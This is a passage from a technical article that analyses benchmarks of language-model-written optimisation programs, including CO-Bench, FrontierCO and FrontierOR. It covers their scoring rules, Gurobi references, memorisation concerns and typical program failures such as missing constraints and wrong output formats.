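| Vehicle routing | HGS | 0.11 | 3.86 | 6.74 | 6.52 |
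| Facility location | Gurobi | 0.00 | 7.31 | 0.01 | 7.41 |
| Choosing p sites for clients | GB21-MH | 0.53 | 2.84 | 0.32 | 70.64 |
| Flexible job shop | CPLEX | 0.00 | 5.05 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Cheapest network joining given points | SCIP-Jack | 0.00 | 8.29 | 0.50 | 5.82 |

The best agent beat the classical solver on two of the 16 sets. This comparison favours the agents because it uses whichever one did best on each set, while a firm would have to choose a program before seeing the results. On the hard vehicle-routing set, FunSearch's program had a gap of 6.52% and Self-Refine's had 27.50%. ReEvo had the lowest average gap over all sets, at 13.25%.

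Both wins are narrow. On the hard routing set, FunSearch led HGS by 0.22 percentage points over ten instances, while the gaps varied between instances by about 2.5 points. HGS also performed much worse than usual. Its gap was 6.74% on the hard instances, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers, compared with 0.11% on the easy ones, which have up to 483. In the other win, Self-Refine's program used the full hour per instance, while KaMIS typically took about four minutes.

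Gurobi is the reference for two problems, and the agents performed far worse than it on both. The best known values for the first of these problems and for hard facility location come from two-hour Gurobi runs, so Gurobi's one-hour result is close to them almost by construction. But the true optimum is at least as good as the value Gurobi found, so an agent's true gap is at least as large as the published one. For the first problem, Feng and colleagues even selected the instances on which Gurobi had the largest MIP gaps after an hour.

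The agents probably did poorly partly because the frameworks chose their programs using instances much smaller than the hard test instances. For the travelling salesman problem, the development instances had 1,000 cities, while the hard ones had between 10,000 and 10 million. For facility location, the development instances had 100 possible sites and the hard ones 2,000. A program can perform well on small instances and run out of time or memory on large ones. This happened on the hard facility-location instances, where failures account for most of the 70.64%. The travelling-salesman result is poor even without such failures. Because the formula divides by the longer route, a gap of 32% means a tour 47% longer than the best known.

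Feng and colleagues suggest a different cause, that language models can combine known algorithms but can't reliably judge which combination will work. The variation between agents fits this explanation, but an agent would need less of that judgement if it tested its programs on larger maps.

### Newer models and familiar instances

The models behind these results date from 2025 or earlier. In *SpecEvo*, Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran all 36 CO-Bench problems in October 2026. Their system uses a small Qwen model to write most of the programs and occasionally calls GPT-5, which is also a 2025 model. It scored 3.8% higher overall than the strongest competing framework and ranked first on more than half of the problems. The competitors were other ways of using language models to search for programs, not classical solvers, so the result doesn't update the counts of 25 and three.

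Another difficulty is that models have probably been trained on some of the instances in OR-Library and TSPLIB, their best known solutions and many papers about solving them. Both collections have been public since the early 1990s, and TSPLIB supplies FrontierCO's easy travelling-salesman set. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark papers, including their descriptions of the programs that did well.

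A language model would find it hard to exploit remembered solutions here, because its program would have to recognise a test instance and contain the solution, which for a large map means thousands of cities in the right order. It could reuse a remembered method much more easily. On the travelling salesman problem, Greedy Refinement's program in CO-Bench used only standard techniques. It began with faster ways to find nearby cities, then added random changes to escape poor tours, and finally added simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse tour early in the search. Feng and colleagues likewise found that the agents' programs mostly reuse published methods.

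A textbook method is good enough for a firm with an ordinary routing problem, but the results may not carry over to a problem with unusual rules, for which no textbook method exists. HeuriGym tries to address this by leaving out the travelling salesman problem and any other problem whose most-cited paper had 1,000 citations or more in May 2025. Models are then less likely to use a memorised algorithm, but they still could, because researchers have since 2001 shared instances of the pickup-and-delivery problem, which HeuriGym includes. HeuriGym's lower scores do not show that models depend on memory, because its rules are more complicated and its scoring is different.

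FrontierCO's hard sets also offer some protection against memorization, because many of their instances have no known optimum. The agents did worse on these sets, with ReEvo's average gap rising from 7.25% to 19.25%, but many of the instances are also much larger. A cleaner test would run the same programs on the public instances and on new ones of the same type and size. If the gaps matched, memorized solutions could not explain the results. Memorized methods would still help on both sets, so their effect would need a separate test.

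## Generated algorithms against a one-hour Gurobi run: FrontierOR

A firm whose planning problem has unusual rules may find no textbook algorithm or published records for it. In *FrontierOR*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 180 specialised problems from operations-research journals and had language models write a program for each. They compared every program with Gurobi, which had up to an hour per instance. The paper appeared in May 2026, and an update added models released up to August. On 39% of the large instances, programs by the best of these models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took no longer than Gurobi and found a solution that was better or at most 1% worse.

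The source papers date from 1992 to 2025, and 69 of them are from 2020 or later. They cover routing, scheduling, production planning, network design and other fields. Each task has five large instances. For the median problem, the smallest of the five has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. The largest instances in the benchmark have around ten million of each. Gurobi reached the one-hour limit without proving an optimum on 46% of the large instances.

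Kong and colleagues chose papers that give a reason to design a special algorithm instead of calling a solver, so the benchmark concentrates on problems where a new algorithm can help most. Many firms have smaller problems that Gurobi solves in seconds, and the 39% is a poor guide to those.

### What the model reads

*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026), which announces a public contest based on the benchmark, includes one complete task. A telecommunications operator has a network of one-way links, each with limited bandwidth. It also has groups of calls, each with an origin, a destination, a bandwidth demand and a revenue. The operator must send each group along a single path or reject it, while losing as little revenue as possible.

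The model gets this problem as continuous prose, without formulas or terms such as "decision variable". It also gets two schemas, which list the fields of the instance file and of the solution file its program must write. It doesn't get the formulation, the Gurobi program, the reference solutions, the checker or any hint about a suitable method. Its program has to work on any instance in the stated format.

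Even a long description can be ambiguous. The telecommunications task defines the cost of rejecting a group as the revenue it would have earned, but another sentence in the description multiplies each cost by the group's demand. For a group with a demand of 5 and a revenue of 40, a program could therefore count a loss of 40 or 200. The schema supports 40, because it describes the field as the "cost incurred if this commodity is rejected". If a model chose the other reading, the feedback would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only crashes.

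### How the tasks were built

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.6 to make a first pass over each paper, copying out the formulation, extracting the settings of the test instances and writing a Gurobi program. The team then ran each task's checker on every solution Gurobi returned. Any violation meant an error in the checker, the Gurobi program or the way one of them read the data, and the team fixed it.

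This cross-check can reveal a constraint that the checker includes and the Gurobi program lacks, but not a rule that Claude Code omitted from the formulation, because the checker and the Gurobi program are both derived from the formulation. Fifteen operations-research experts therefore spent three weeks comparing the tasks with the original papers. They checked whether the formulation was complete, the description had only one reasonable interpretation, the Gurobi program followed the formulation, and the checker tested all the hard constraints and nothing else.

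The experts found wrong indices, ambiguous descriptions, missing constraints and checkers that tested little or nothing. After several rounds of repairs, an audited release has 1,080 instances, six per task, each with a reference solution that its checker accepts. The possible confusion between 40 and 200 suggests that some ambiguities survived, but finding faults before release is an improvement on the older word-problem collections.

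### From one program to a score

Each program runs on one processor core with a one-hour limit per instance and no network access. It can use Python's scientific libraries and Gurobi 12, the solver that also produced the reference solutions. A generated program can therefore beat the reference run by using Gurobi more effectively, as several of the best ones do.

The program first has to solve a tiny instance. It fails if it runs out of time, returns an infeasible solution or has a gap of more than 10% to the reference. For example, one program in the contest announcement loses revenue of 111 on the tiny telecommunications instance, which is 73% worse than the reference's loss of 64. FrontierOR would therefore reject the program without running it on the five large instances, and would count all five as failures.

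The checker typically allows constraint violations of up to 0.00001, ten times Gurobi's default tolerance, so a correct Gurobi solution should pass. It also recomputes the objective value, and the contest rejects a solution if the program's reported value differs from the recomputed one by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.5%.

For a minimisation problem, let z be the program's objective value and z_G that of the reference run, and let t and t_G be their running times. The gap to the reference is

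g = (z − z_G) / |z_G|.

For a maximisation problem, the sign is reversed. If the optimum is zero, an absolute tolerance replaces the percentage. FrontierOR reports four scores.

| Score | Measured over | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Execution rate | 180 tasks | the model's first program runs without crashing |
| Feasibility | 900 large instances | the program returns a feasible solution within the hour |
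| Solution quality | 900 large instances | the solution is feasible and g ≤ 0.01 |
| Quality-time efficiency (QTE) | 900 large instances | the solution is feasible, g ≤ 0.01 and t ≤ t_G |

As a formula, with each bracket equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't,

QTE = (1/900) × Σ [feasible] × [g ≤ 0.01] × [t ≤ t_G].

An infeasible solution therefore lowers three of the four scores, and a solution far better than Gurobi's counts no more than one that is 0.9% worse. The difficulty of the time condition depends on how long Gurobi ran. A program has only ten seconds if Gurobi proved optimality in ten seconds, while nearly any program that finishes within the limit meets the condition if Gurobi used the whole hour.

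### Fifty-three bins in 7 seconds or in 306

In a bin-packing task based on a 2016 paper by Brandão and Pedroso, two generated programs found equally good solutions, but only one met the time condition. The task is to pack items of various sizes into as few identical bins as possible. On one large instance, the Gurobi reference run used 53 bins and took 161.55 seconds. A program by GPT-5.3-Codex also used 53 bins but took 306.08 seconds, so it passed on solution quality and failed on QTE. A program by GPT-5.6-Sol used 53 bins, took 6.58 seconds and passed both.

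Both generated programs started from a packing with 54 bins. Returning that packing immediately would not have helped, because 54 is 1.9% more than the reference's 53, and the allowance is 1%. When the reference uses fewer than 100 bins, 1% is less than one bin, so a program has to match the reference.

GPT-5.3-Codex's program has a variable for each combination of item type and bin. Since the bins are identical, swapping the contents of two bins changes the variables' values but not the packing. A solver can spend a long time examining these equivalent solutions, which is probably partly why the program was slow.

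GPT-5.6-Sol's program instead decides how many times to use each pattern, where a pattern is one way to fill a bin. There are too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few and adds others only when they could improve the solution. This method is called column generation because each new pattern adds a column to the table of coefficients.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units, and we need to pack two items of size 4 and four of size 3. The program starts with two patterns, one with two items of size 4 and the other with three of size 3. The linear relaxation uses the first pattern once and the second 4/3 times, for a total of 2.33 bins. Its dual, like the one in the labour example above, assigns each item a value. An item of size 4 has a value of 1/2 because two of them take up one bin, and an item of size 3 has a value of 1/3 because three of them do.

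The program then looks for a pattern whose items have a total price above 1, meaning they are worth more than the bin they occupy. This search is a small knapsack problem. One item of size 4 and two of size 3 fill a bin exactly and have a total price of 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so the program adds this pattern. Using it twice packs everything into two bins instead of the three needed with the starting patterns.

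When no remaining pattern is worth more than 1, the relaxation is solved. The program then looks for the best whole-number combination of the patterns it has found. This step can miss the optimum, because the best packing may need a pattern that the relaxation never used. Here the result matched the reference.

GPT-5.6-Sol's program used Gurobi to solve the relaxation and to find new patterns, so the factor of 25 separates two ways of using Gurobi. The reference program was specialised, using a compressed network model in which each path represents a filled bin. Some of the other references are specialised too. In one problem, an airline must decide which combinations of 168 tickets to offer. Listing every combination would take 2¹⁶⁸ − 1 variables, so the reference program uses column generation.

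### Where Claude Fable 5 lost points

Claude Fable 5's programs returned feasible solutions on 69% of the large instances. Their solutions were within 1% of Gurobi's or better on 60% of all large instances, and on 39% the programs were also at least as fast. The most common reason for failing to meet both standards was a missing or infeasible solution, which occurred on 31% of the instances. The programs were good enough but too slow on another 21%, and their solutions were feasible but too poor on 9%.

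The table gives Fable 5's scores alongside those of seven other models from an earlier evaluation. The comparison is rough because that evaluation used older Gurobi references. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Evaluation | Execution rate | Feasibility | Solution quality | QTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | current | 99 | 69 | 60 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | earlier | 93 | 62 | 48 | 31 |
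| GPT-5.3-Codex | earlier | 98 | 60 | 48 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | earlier | 93 | 61 | 52 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | earlier | 74 | 42 | 31 | 17 |
| Grok-4.20 | earlier | 74 | 28 | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | earlier | 60 | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | earlier | 47 | 18 | 13 | 6 |

Writing code that runs is no longer the main difficulty for the strongest models. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs ran on 98% of the tasks but met the full standard on only 26% of the instances.

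The current evaluation covers twelve models. Kong and colleagues report how many of each model's solutions they compared with Gurobi's. The percentages below are these counts divided by the number of instances. The last column covers a subset of 50 hard tasks, where Gurobi often reached its time limit.

| Model | Feasible, all tasks | Within 1%, all tasks | Within 1%, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
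| Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 60 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 42 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 35 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34 | 29 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 22 | 10 |
| Grok-4.20 | 21 | 18 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Fable 5's 67% here is slightly below its published feasibility of 69%, probably because the counts leave out solutions without a finite objective value.

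The older models did worse in the current evaluation than in the earlier one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's feasibility fell from 61% to 46% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 60% to 47%. The models are the same, so the cause must be revised tasks and checks, or newly generated programs. A difference of a few points between two models in either table is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The results also depend on chance. Each model writes one program per task, so a single mistake can make the program fail on all five instances. If the five usually pass or fail together, the results amount to 180 independent tests rather than 900, and the margin of error on Fable 5's 39% is about seven percentage points either way.

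The models differ mainly in how many problems they can find feasible solutions for. About 90% of LLaMA-4-Maverick's feasible solutions were within 1% of Gurobi's, the same share as for Fable 5. LLaMA's 84 feasible solutions presumably came from easier tasks, which would raise its share. But even on the instances that both models solved, Fable 5's solutions were only about 4% to 6% better on average.

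Fable 5's feasible solutions were on average 3.8% better than Gurobi's, and 11% better on the hard tasks. A few instances where Gurobi ran out of time with a poor incumbent can raise these averages. QTE gives no credit for such improvements over Gurobi, but it penalises infeasible solutions, which the averages leave out.

Stronger models have appeared since August. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, gave 30 of the tasks to agents using OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. However, they let the agents test their programs first and barred them from calling a solver, so their results can't be compared directly with the 39%.

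### A speed-up that mostly disappeared

The earlier version of the paper reported that generated programs were roughly three to five times faster than Gurobi when they reached the required quality. The comparison favored the generated programs because they were timed only until their first solution within 1% of Gurobi's final value, while Gurobi was timed for its whole run, including the time spent proving optimality.

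The current version compares total running times. For each solution that is good enough, it calculates

Δt = (2/π) × arctan(ln(t_G / t)),

which is positive if the program was faster than Gurobi and zero if they took equally long. The logarithm treats twice as fast and twice as slow symmetrically, and the arctangent keeps extreme ratios from dominating the average.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.627 in the earlier version, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 4.5 times, and 0.046 in the current version, or about 1.08 times. The tasks and references also changed, but the new definition probably accounts for most of the drop. Fable 5 averaged −0.021, so its good solutions took about as long as Gurobi's or slightly longer. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.369, or nearly twice Gurobi's speed, but it produced fewer than half as many good solutions as Fable 5.

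The new comparison still gives heuristics an advantage, because Gurobi's time includes time spent on the proof of optimality. For a firm that needs only the plan, a fairer comparison would use a Gurobi run set to stop at a small MIP gap.

### Solver calls, heuristics and mixtures

Kong and colleagues had language-model agents sort the programs by their main method. An operations-research expert first reviewed 50 cases, and the team used the errors found to improve the agents' instructions. The simplest method is a direct solver call, where the program writes one formulation and passes it to Gurobi. Of LLaMA-4-Maverick's 152 classified programs, 151 used this method. In the earlier evaluation, direct calls made up 72% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's programs and 37% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

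Other programs split the problem into parts, as GPT-5.6-Sol's bin-packing program does, or build a solution step by step without revising it. In a vehicle-routing task, a program by Qwen3-Coder-Plus fills each vehicle with whatever still fits. Local search, which starts from a complete solution and keeps changing it, accounted for 27% of Opus's programs, and another 27% combined a heuristic with a solver. A program by Gemini 3.1 Pro also combines the two to sort points into clusters. A heuristic proposes many possible clusters, Gurobi selects the best set of them, and the program repeats both steps.

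The paper suggests that this variety helps explain Opus's high score in the earlier evaluation. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because stronger models write more hybrid and local-search programs and also make fewer mistakes of every kind. Separating the two effects would require comparing different methods written by the same model on the same tasks.

The orienteering task allows a small comparison of this sort, though between two models. The program must plan a round trip through some of 500 locations, collecting as much prize money as possible within a travel limit. Opus 4.6's program used only heuristics and collected between 6.83% and 20.43% less than the reference. Fable 5's program found a tour with a heuristic and gave it to a solver to improve, ruling out separate loops only when they appeared. Its gap to the reference was below 0.01% on all five instances.

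Both programs ran for about an hour per instance, so running time does not explain the difference. Fable 5's tours all pass on solution quality, but a program that takes an hour can pass on QTE only on instances where Gurobi also used nearly the whole hour.

### The missing first hour and other failures

One of the tasks is to schedule power stations. The program determines when to switch each generator on and how much electricity it produces in each period. The schedule has to meet demand in many possible scenarios at the lowest expected cost. All generators are off before the first period. Limits apply to a generator's output in the period when it starts and to how much that output can rise afterwards.

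Qwen3.8-Max's program applied the limits like this, in simplified form:

```
for t in periods:
    if t > 0:
        limit the change in output from t-1 to t
```

Python counts from zero, so the first period is t = 0. The program skips it, presumably because there is no earlier period in the data to compare it with. As a result, a generator can start the day at any level. On the tiny instance, one produced 166.88 units where the start-up limit was 140, and the checker rejected the solution. Fable 5's program has one more case:

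```
    else:
        output[0] <= start_limit * started[0]
```

The limit applies if the generator starts in the first period. If the generator stays off, its output must be zero. This program passed the small test.

The mistake is a silent failure of the kind ReLoop is meant to detect. A power company that followed the plan would schedule a generator to produce more power than it can deliver in the first hour, though all the later periods are correct. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake, because programmers often skip the first iteration of a loop to avoid reading data that doesn't exist.

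Kong and colleagues had agents assign each faulty program a main cause from five categories. One category is errors in individual constraints, such as the missing limit, and these errors can also make a problem too strict. In a delivery task, Claude Opus 4.6 used the position constraints described earlier for the travelling salesman problem, but it had a single variable for each road, covering both directions. It wrote the constraint once for each direction, so using a road between customers i and j required i to come before j and j to come before i. This is impossible, so no vehicle could drive from one customer to another. On the tiny instance, the resulting plan cost 2,480.76, which is 78% more than the reference's 1,395.76.

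DeepSeek-R1 made a broader error, in the overall formulation, on a task where selected items may turn out to be worth less than expected. It added a variable that could absorb any such loss without a penalty in the objective, which removed the uncertainty from the problem. The program reported an objective value of −9,274.33, where lower is better. This was about 11% better than the −8,385.74 that the checker calculated for the same selection.

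Some heuristics fail because they stop too early. In a vehicle-routing task with two vehicles, DeepSeek-R1's program started with many short routes and merged them until no merge saved distance. It still had routes left over, and assigned two of them to a third vehicle that didn't exist. Other failures are ordinary programming errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to colour a network so that no neighbouring points have the same colour. The program started with half the number of points in conflict, then updated this figure as if it were the number of conflicting pairs. The count reached zero while two neighbours still had the same colour, and the program returned the colouring without checking it again.

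The last category is output in the wrong form, which may be partly the benchmark's fault. In the telecommunications task, DeepSeek-R1's program used the labels −3 and −4 for the links of rejected groups, and the checker rejected the solution because the network has no such links. But the task description presents rejection as sending a group along an artificial link, and the solution file has to list the links each group uses, so inventing labels was reasonable. The routing itself may have been correct. An error like this takes minutes to fix, but it scores zero, just as a missing constraint does.

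In the earlier evaluation, flawed formulations were the largest group of failures for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose failures more often came from heuristics that did not search well enough. The weaker models also made many errors in individual constraints and in the output format. Better models thus seem to fail later in the process, after they have understood the problem. The categories are approximate because many programs have several faults and the agents had to choose one as the main cause.

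The scores above all come from the main test, where a model has to work out the formulation for itself. A low QTE score can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the problem, or that it understood the problem but designed a poor algorithm. Kong and colleagues also ran a test in which they gave the models the formulation, which helps to separate these two explanations.

### Models that remember the papers

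All 180 problems come from published papers, many of which may have been in a model's training data. Kong and colleagues audited the models for memorization and flagged 103 tasks for Claude Fable 5, but found little effect on its scores.

This is reassuring, but as with the older public instances, remembering a method helps a model more than remembering a result. Column generation for bin packing appears in hundreds of papers and textbooks, and a model could know it well without recognising the paper behind the task. So a model may already know how to solve a task that the audit did not flag.

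The contest should provide some evidence on less familiar problems, because its final round in February 2027 will use new ones from outside the benchmark. Its scores will not be directly comparable with Fable 5's 39%. Programs in the main track can use only open-source software, and in the qualifying rounds they have between ten seconds and five minutes per instance. Teams can also test and revise their programs before submitting them.

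## How the score depends on the Gurobi run and the scoring rule

Claude Fable 5's programs scored 39% on FrontierOR, but they would have scored differently with a different Gurobi reference run, time rule or tolerance. *FrontierOR* includes several alternative scorings, which show how much some of these choices matter.

### References without a proof

Kong and colleagues list 471 of the 900 references (52.3%) as incumbents rather than proved optima. They give two slightly lower figures, 46% and 48.1%, for the share of runs that used up the hour. Among the incumbents with an available MIP gap, the median gap is 24.3%.

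Suppose the task is to minimise cost, and the reference run ends with an incumbent of 100 and a MIP gap of 24.3%. The bound is then 75.7, so the optimum lies between 75.7 and 100. A generated program that returns 101 passes on solution quality, but its plan could cost between 1% and 33% more than the best one.

The incumbent may still be optimal, since a large MIP gap can also come from a loose bound. But on more than half of the instances, "within 1% of Gurobi" compares the program's solution with the incumbent from an unfinished Gurobi search, and neither solution's distance from the optimum is known. On the other 429 instances, it means the program's solution is within about 1% of the optimum.

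### Why four models score higher on harder tasks

On the Hard subset, FrontierOR's 50 most difficult tasks, all twelve models found good solutions less often than on the full benchmark, but four of them had a higher QTE.

| Model | Solution quality, all tasks | QTE, all tasks | Solution quality, Hard | QTE, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 39 | 53 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
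| Kimi K3 | 35 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 32 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

The time condition excludes very little when Gurobi uses its full hour, as it does on nearly all Hard instances. Fable 5 lost only two points to the condition on those instances. On the other 130 tasks, the published averages imply that its solution quality was about 63% and its QTE about 34%, so nearly half of its good solutions were too slow to meet the time condition.

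The way Kong and colleagues chose the Hard tasks contributes to this. A task qualified if it had recorded Gurobi runs that ended without a proof, or if its median Gurobi runtime was in the slowest quarter. The subset therefore contains problems that are hard for Gurobi with the reference formulation, and some of them may be easier to solve with another method.

On such an instance, a program could even pass without improving on the reference. If it gave Gurobi the reference formulation and stopped after 59 minutes, it would probably return the same incumbent and meet both conditions. On an instance that Gurobi solves in ten seconds, the same program would also need about ten seconds, and a short delay in reading the data could make it fail, because the rule allows a 1% tolerance on quality but none on time. If the recorded Gurobi times also exclude the time needed to build the model, as Gurobi's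 own runtime does, this program would nearly always fail. Rescoring with a time allowance of, say, 10% would show how many late solutions were near misses.

### Algorithms from the source papers as the reference

Kong and colleagues reimplemented all 180 of the specialised algorithms that the source papers give for these problems. About half of the originals use column generation or branch and cut, which adds cutting planes during the search. The new versions are in Python and call Gurobi where the method needs a solver. Some originals used other languages or features of other solvers, so the new versions may be slower or less effective than the published ones.

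These algorithms, scored in the same way as the language models' programs, had a solution quality of 79% and a QTE of 63% against Gurobi. For Fable 5's 39%, 63% is therefore a more realistic benchmark than 100%. The algorithms may have missed the quality standard on the other 21% of instances because the new versions have faults, or because Gurobi has improved since the papers appeared.

When these algorithms replaced Gurobi as the reference, the twelve models' mean QTE fell from 20.0% to 13.7%. The table shows the change for six of the models, in percent.

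| Model | QTE, all tasks: Gurobi → paper's algorithm | QTE, Hard: Gurobi → paper's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 39 → 22 | 51 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 → 17 | 36 → 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 → 16 | 23 → 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 → 18 | 23 → 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 → 17 | 24 → 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 → 16 | 22 → 12 |

Fable 5's score on the Hard subset fell by 61%. The four models that had done better on the Hard tasks no longer did, which is good evidence that Gurobi's hour-long runs had caused the difference.

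Fable 5's solution quality barely changed when the experts' specialised algorithms replaced Gurobi as the reference, falling from 60% to 58% on all tasks and from 53% to 51% on the Hard ones. However, those algorithms were usually faster than its programs. Opus 4.6's quality fell further, from 36% to 26% on the Hard tasks. Only LLaMA-4-Maverick's score rose, from 4.3% to 4.6%, presumably because the specialised algorithms were worse or slower than Gurobi on a few instances the model had solved.

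The original scores are the better reference for a firm that would otherwise write down the standard formulation and run Gurobi overnight, while the lower ones are better for a firm that employs specialists who read the journals.

### Moving the 1% threshold

The quality threshold affects the score much less than the reference does. Kong and colleagues rescored every program with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Loosening the threshold from 0% to 10% raised QTE on the full benchmark by 5.1 points on average and by 9.3 at most. At 10%, Fable 5 scored 42.8% on all tasks and 58.4% on the Hard ones, only four and seven points higher than at 1%. So few of its failures are plans that narrowly miss the threshold.

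Small differences between models are less stable. With no allowance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.1% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22.3%. With an allowance of 10%, GPT-5.3-Codex was ahead, with 28.4% against 27.6%.

A program can fail a 0% threshold even when its objective value differs from Gurobi's by less than the MIP gap at which Gurobi stops.

A 1% threshold is also easier to meet when the objective includes fixed costs. Suppose the best plan for a delivery firm costs 1,000, of which 900 is rent that is the same under every plan and 100 is for driving. A program whose routes cost 110 gives a total of 1,010 and passes. If the objective covered only driving, the same routes would be 10% above the best cost and the program would fail.

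### Averages over successful runs

FrontierOR's average speed advantage can mislead because it covers only solutions that are good enough. On the Hard subset, LLaMA-4-Maverick has the highest average of the twelve models, equivalent to running about 14 times as fast as Gurobi, but that average covers only seven of the 250 instances. Fable 5's average is equivalent to running about 1.2 times as fast as Gurobi and covers 133 instances. Kong and colleagues warn against ranking models by these averages.

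Comparing two models only on the instances that both solved removes the difference in difficulty but leaves out the failures. Reports of average speed or quality therefore need to include the success rate as well, and the model with the better average can have the lower success rate.

### A Gurobi baseline written by ChatGPT

*Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained to answer directly instead of writing a program. A local search then repairs the answer if it violates a constraint. The main task is minor embedding, fitting a network of variables onto the sparser network of qubits on a quantum computer's chip. Each variable gets a chain of up to three connected qubits, and the chains must not overlap. About half of the instances have no solution.

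For the comparison with Gurobi, ChatGPT wrote a formulation and the solver code from a single prompt. Gurobi then ran for up to 60 seconds per instance in its default mode, or up to 30 seconds with NoRel, a heuristic that looks for solutions without first solving the relaxation. In the table, the gap is the distance to the best known solution. The column that includes failures combines the two columns before it and, following FrontierCO, counts each failure as a gap of 100%.

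| Method | Solved, of feasible instances (%) | Gap on solved instances (%) | Gap including failures (%) | Infeasible instances recognised (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, default | 54.6 | 6.23 | 48.8 | 17.2 | 47.0 |
| Gurobi, NoRel | 72.8 | 5.76 | 31.4 | not applicable | 25.3 |
| Llama and local search | 93.8 | 8.02 | 13.7 | 99.8 | 10.2 |

Gurobi scores better on the solved instances but far worse when the score includes failures. Both comparisons are correct, but the one that includes failures matters more to a firm that needs a plan every time.

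The bigger problem is the formulation. Wang and colleagues used a better one to label their data. It lists the possible chains in advance and has Gurobi select among them, also within 60 seconds. An instance could be labelled "infeasible" only if a quick preliminary test ruled it out or Gurobi proved with this formulation that it had no solution. Their other labelling method, a heuristic, can find solutions but can't prove that none exist. The preliminary test and Gurobi with this formulation should therefore recognise nearly all of the infeasible instances, on which the ChatGPT version scored 17.2%.

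When Gurobi recognises an infeasible instance, it proves that no solution exists, whereas the Llama model only predicts this. A model that answered "no" every time would score 100% in the column for recognising infeasible instances.

The comparison is still informative for someone who has no optimisation expert and would otherwise ask ChatGPT for solver code, but it is not good evidence of what Gurobi can do on this problem.

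### When to stop the clock

Comparing total running times counts against Gurobi the time it spends proving optimality, which a heuristic never attempts. Suppose a minimisation problem has an optimum of 100. Gurobi finds a solution worth 120 after 10 seconds, one worth 100.5 after 40 seconds and one worth 100 after 200 seconds, but takes until 600 seconds to prove that nothing better exists. A generated program returns a solution worth 100.8 after 300 seconds.

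| Measure | Gurobi | Generated program |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 600 s | 300 s |
| Time to reach 1% above the optimum | 40 s | 300 s |
| Primal integral over 600 s (lower is better) | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The program passes on QTE because its solution is within 1% of Gurobi's and it took half the time. However, Gurobi had found a better solution more than four minutes before the program returned anything.

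Time to a target value excludes the time Gurobi spends on the proof after reaching that value, provided that the evaluator applies the measure to both Gurobi and the generated programs. FrontierOR's earlier version applied it only to the generated programs. The measure also requires knowing a good target in advance. A planner watching this Gurobi run at 40 seconds would see a cost of 100.5 but would not know that it was within 1% of the optimum until the lower bound had risen far enough.

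The primal integral, which Timo Berthold introduced in 2013, measures the whole course of a run instead of a single moment. GAMS, a company that sells software for writing optimisation models, uses a version of it in MIPfeas, a solver benchmark that it launched in March 2026. If x* is the optimal or best known value and x(t) the incumbent after t seconds, the penalty at that moment is

p(t) = (x(t) − x*) / max(|x(t)|, |x*|).

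The penalty is 2 as long as there is no feasible solution, and 1 if the incumbent and the optimum have opposite signs. The primal integral is the average penalty over the run:

P(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt.

In the example, Gurobi's first 10 seconds contribute 10 × 2 = 20. The next 30 seconds contribute 30 × 20/120 = 5, and the 160 after that contribute about 0.8. Dividing the total of 25.8 by 600 gives Gurobi a score of 0.04. The program has a penalty of 2 for its first 300 seconds, which accounts for nearly all of its score of 1.00.

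That may be too harsh, because the program might have found a good solution after five seconds and written it to the file only at the end. An evaluator needs a record of every improvement to calculate a primal integral fairly, but most benchmarks for generated programs collect only the final solution. *FrontierOR* lists this among its limitations.

MIPfeas runs each solver for 600 seconds on 233 instances from MIPLIB 2017. In the October 2026 results, the winner can change depending on the measure used.

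| Solver | Primal integral (geometric mean) | Instances with a feasible solution | Instances solved to a proved optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuOpt | 0.0088 | 232 | 86 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 217 | 128 |
| COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, average | 0.0122 | 226 | 180 |
| COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, best on each instance | 0.0044 | 232 | 212 |

cuOpt is an open-source solver from Nvidia that runs on graphics processors, HiGHS is another open-source solver, and the other three are commercial. By the primal integral, cuOpt did better than the commercial solvers' average and about five times better than HiGHS. But it proved far fewer optima than either. A generated heuristic resembles cuOpt in this respect, only more so, because it usually proves nothing at all.

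### Threads, settings and luck

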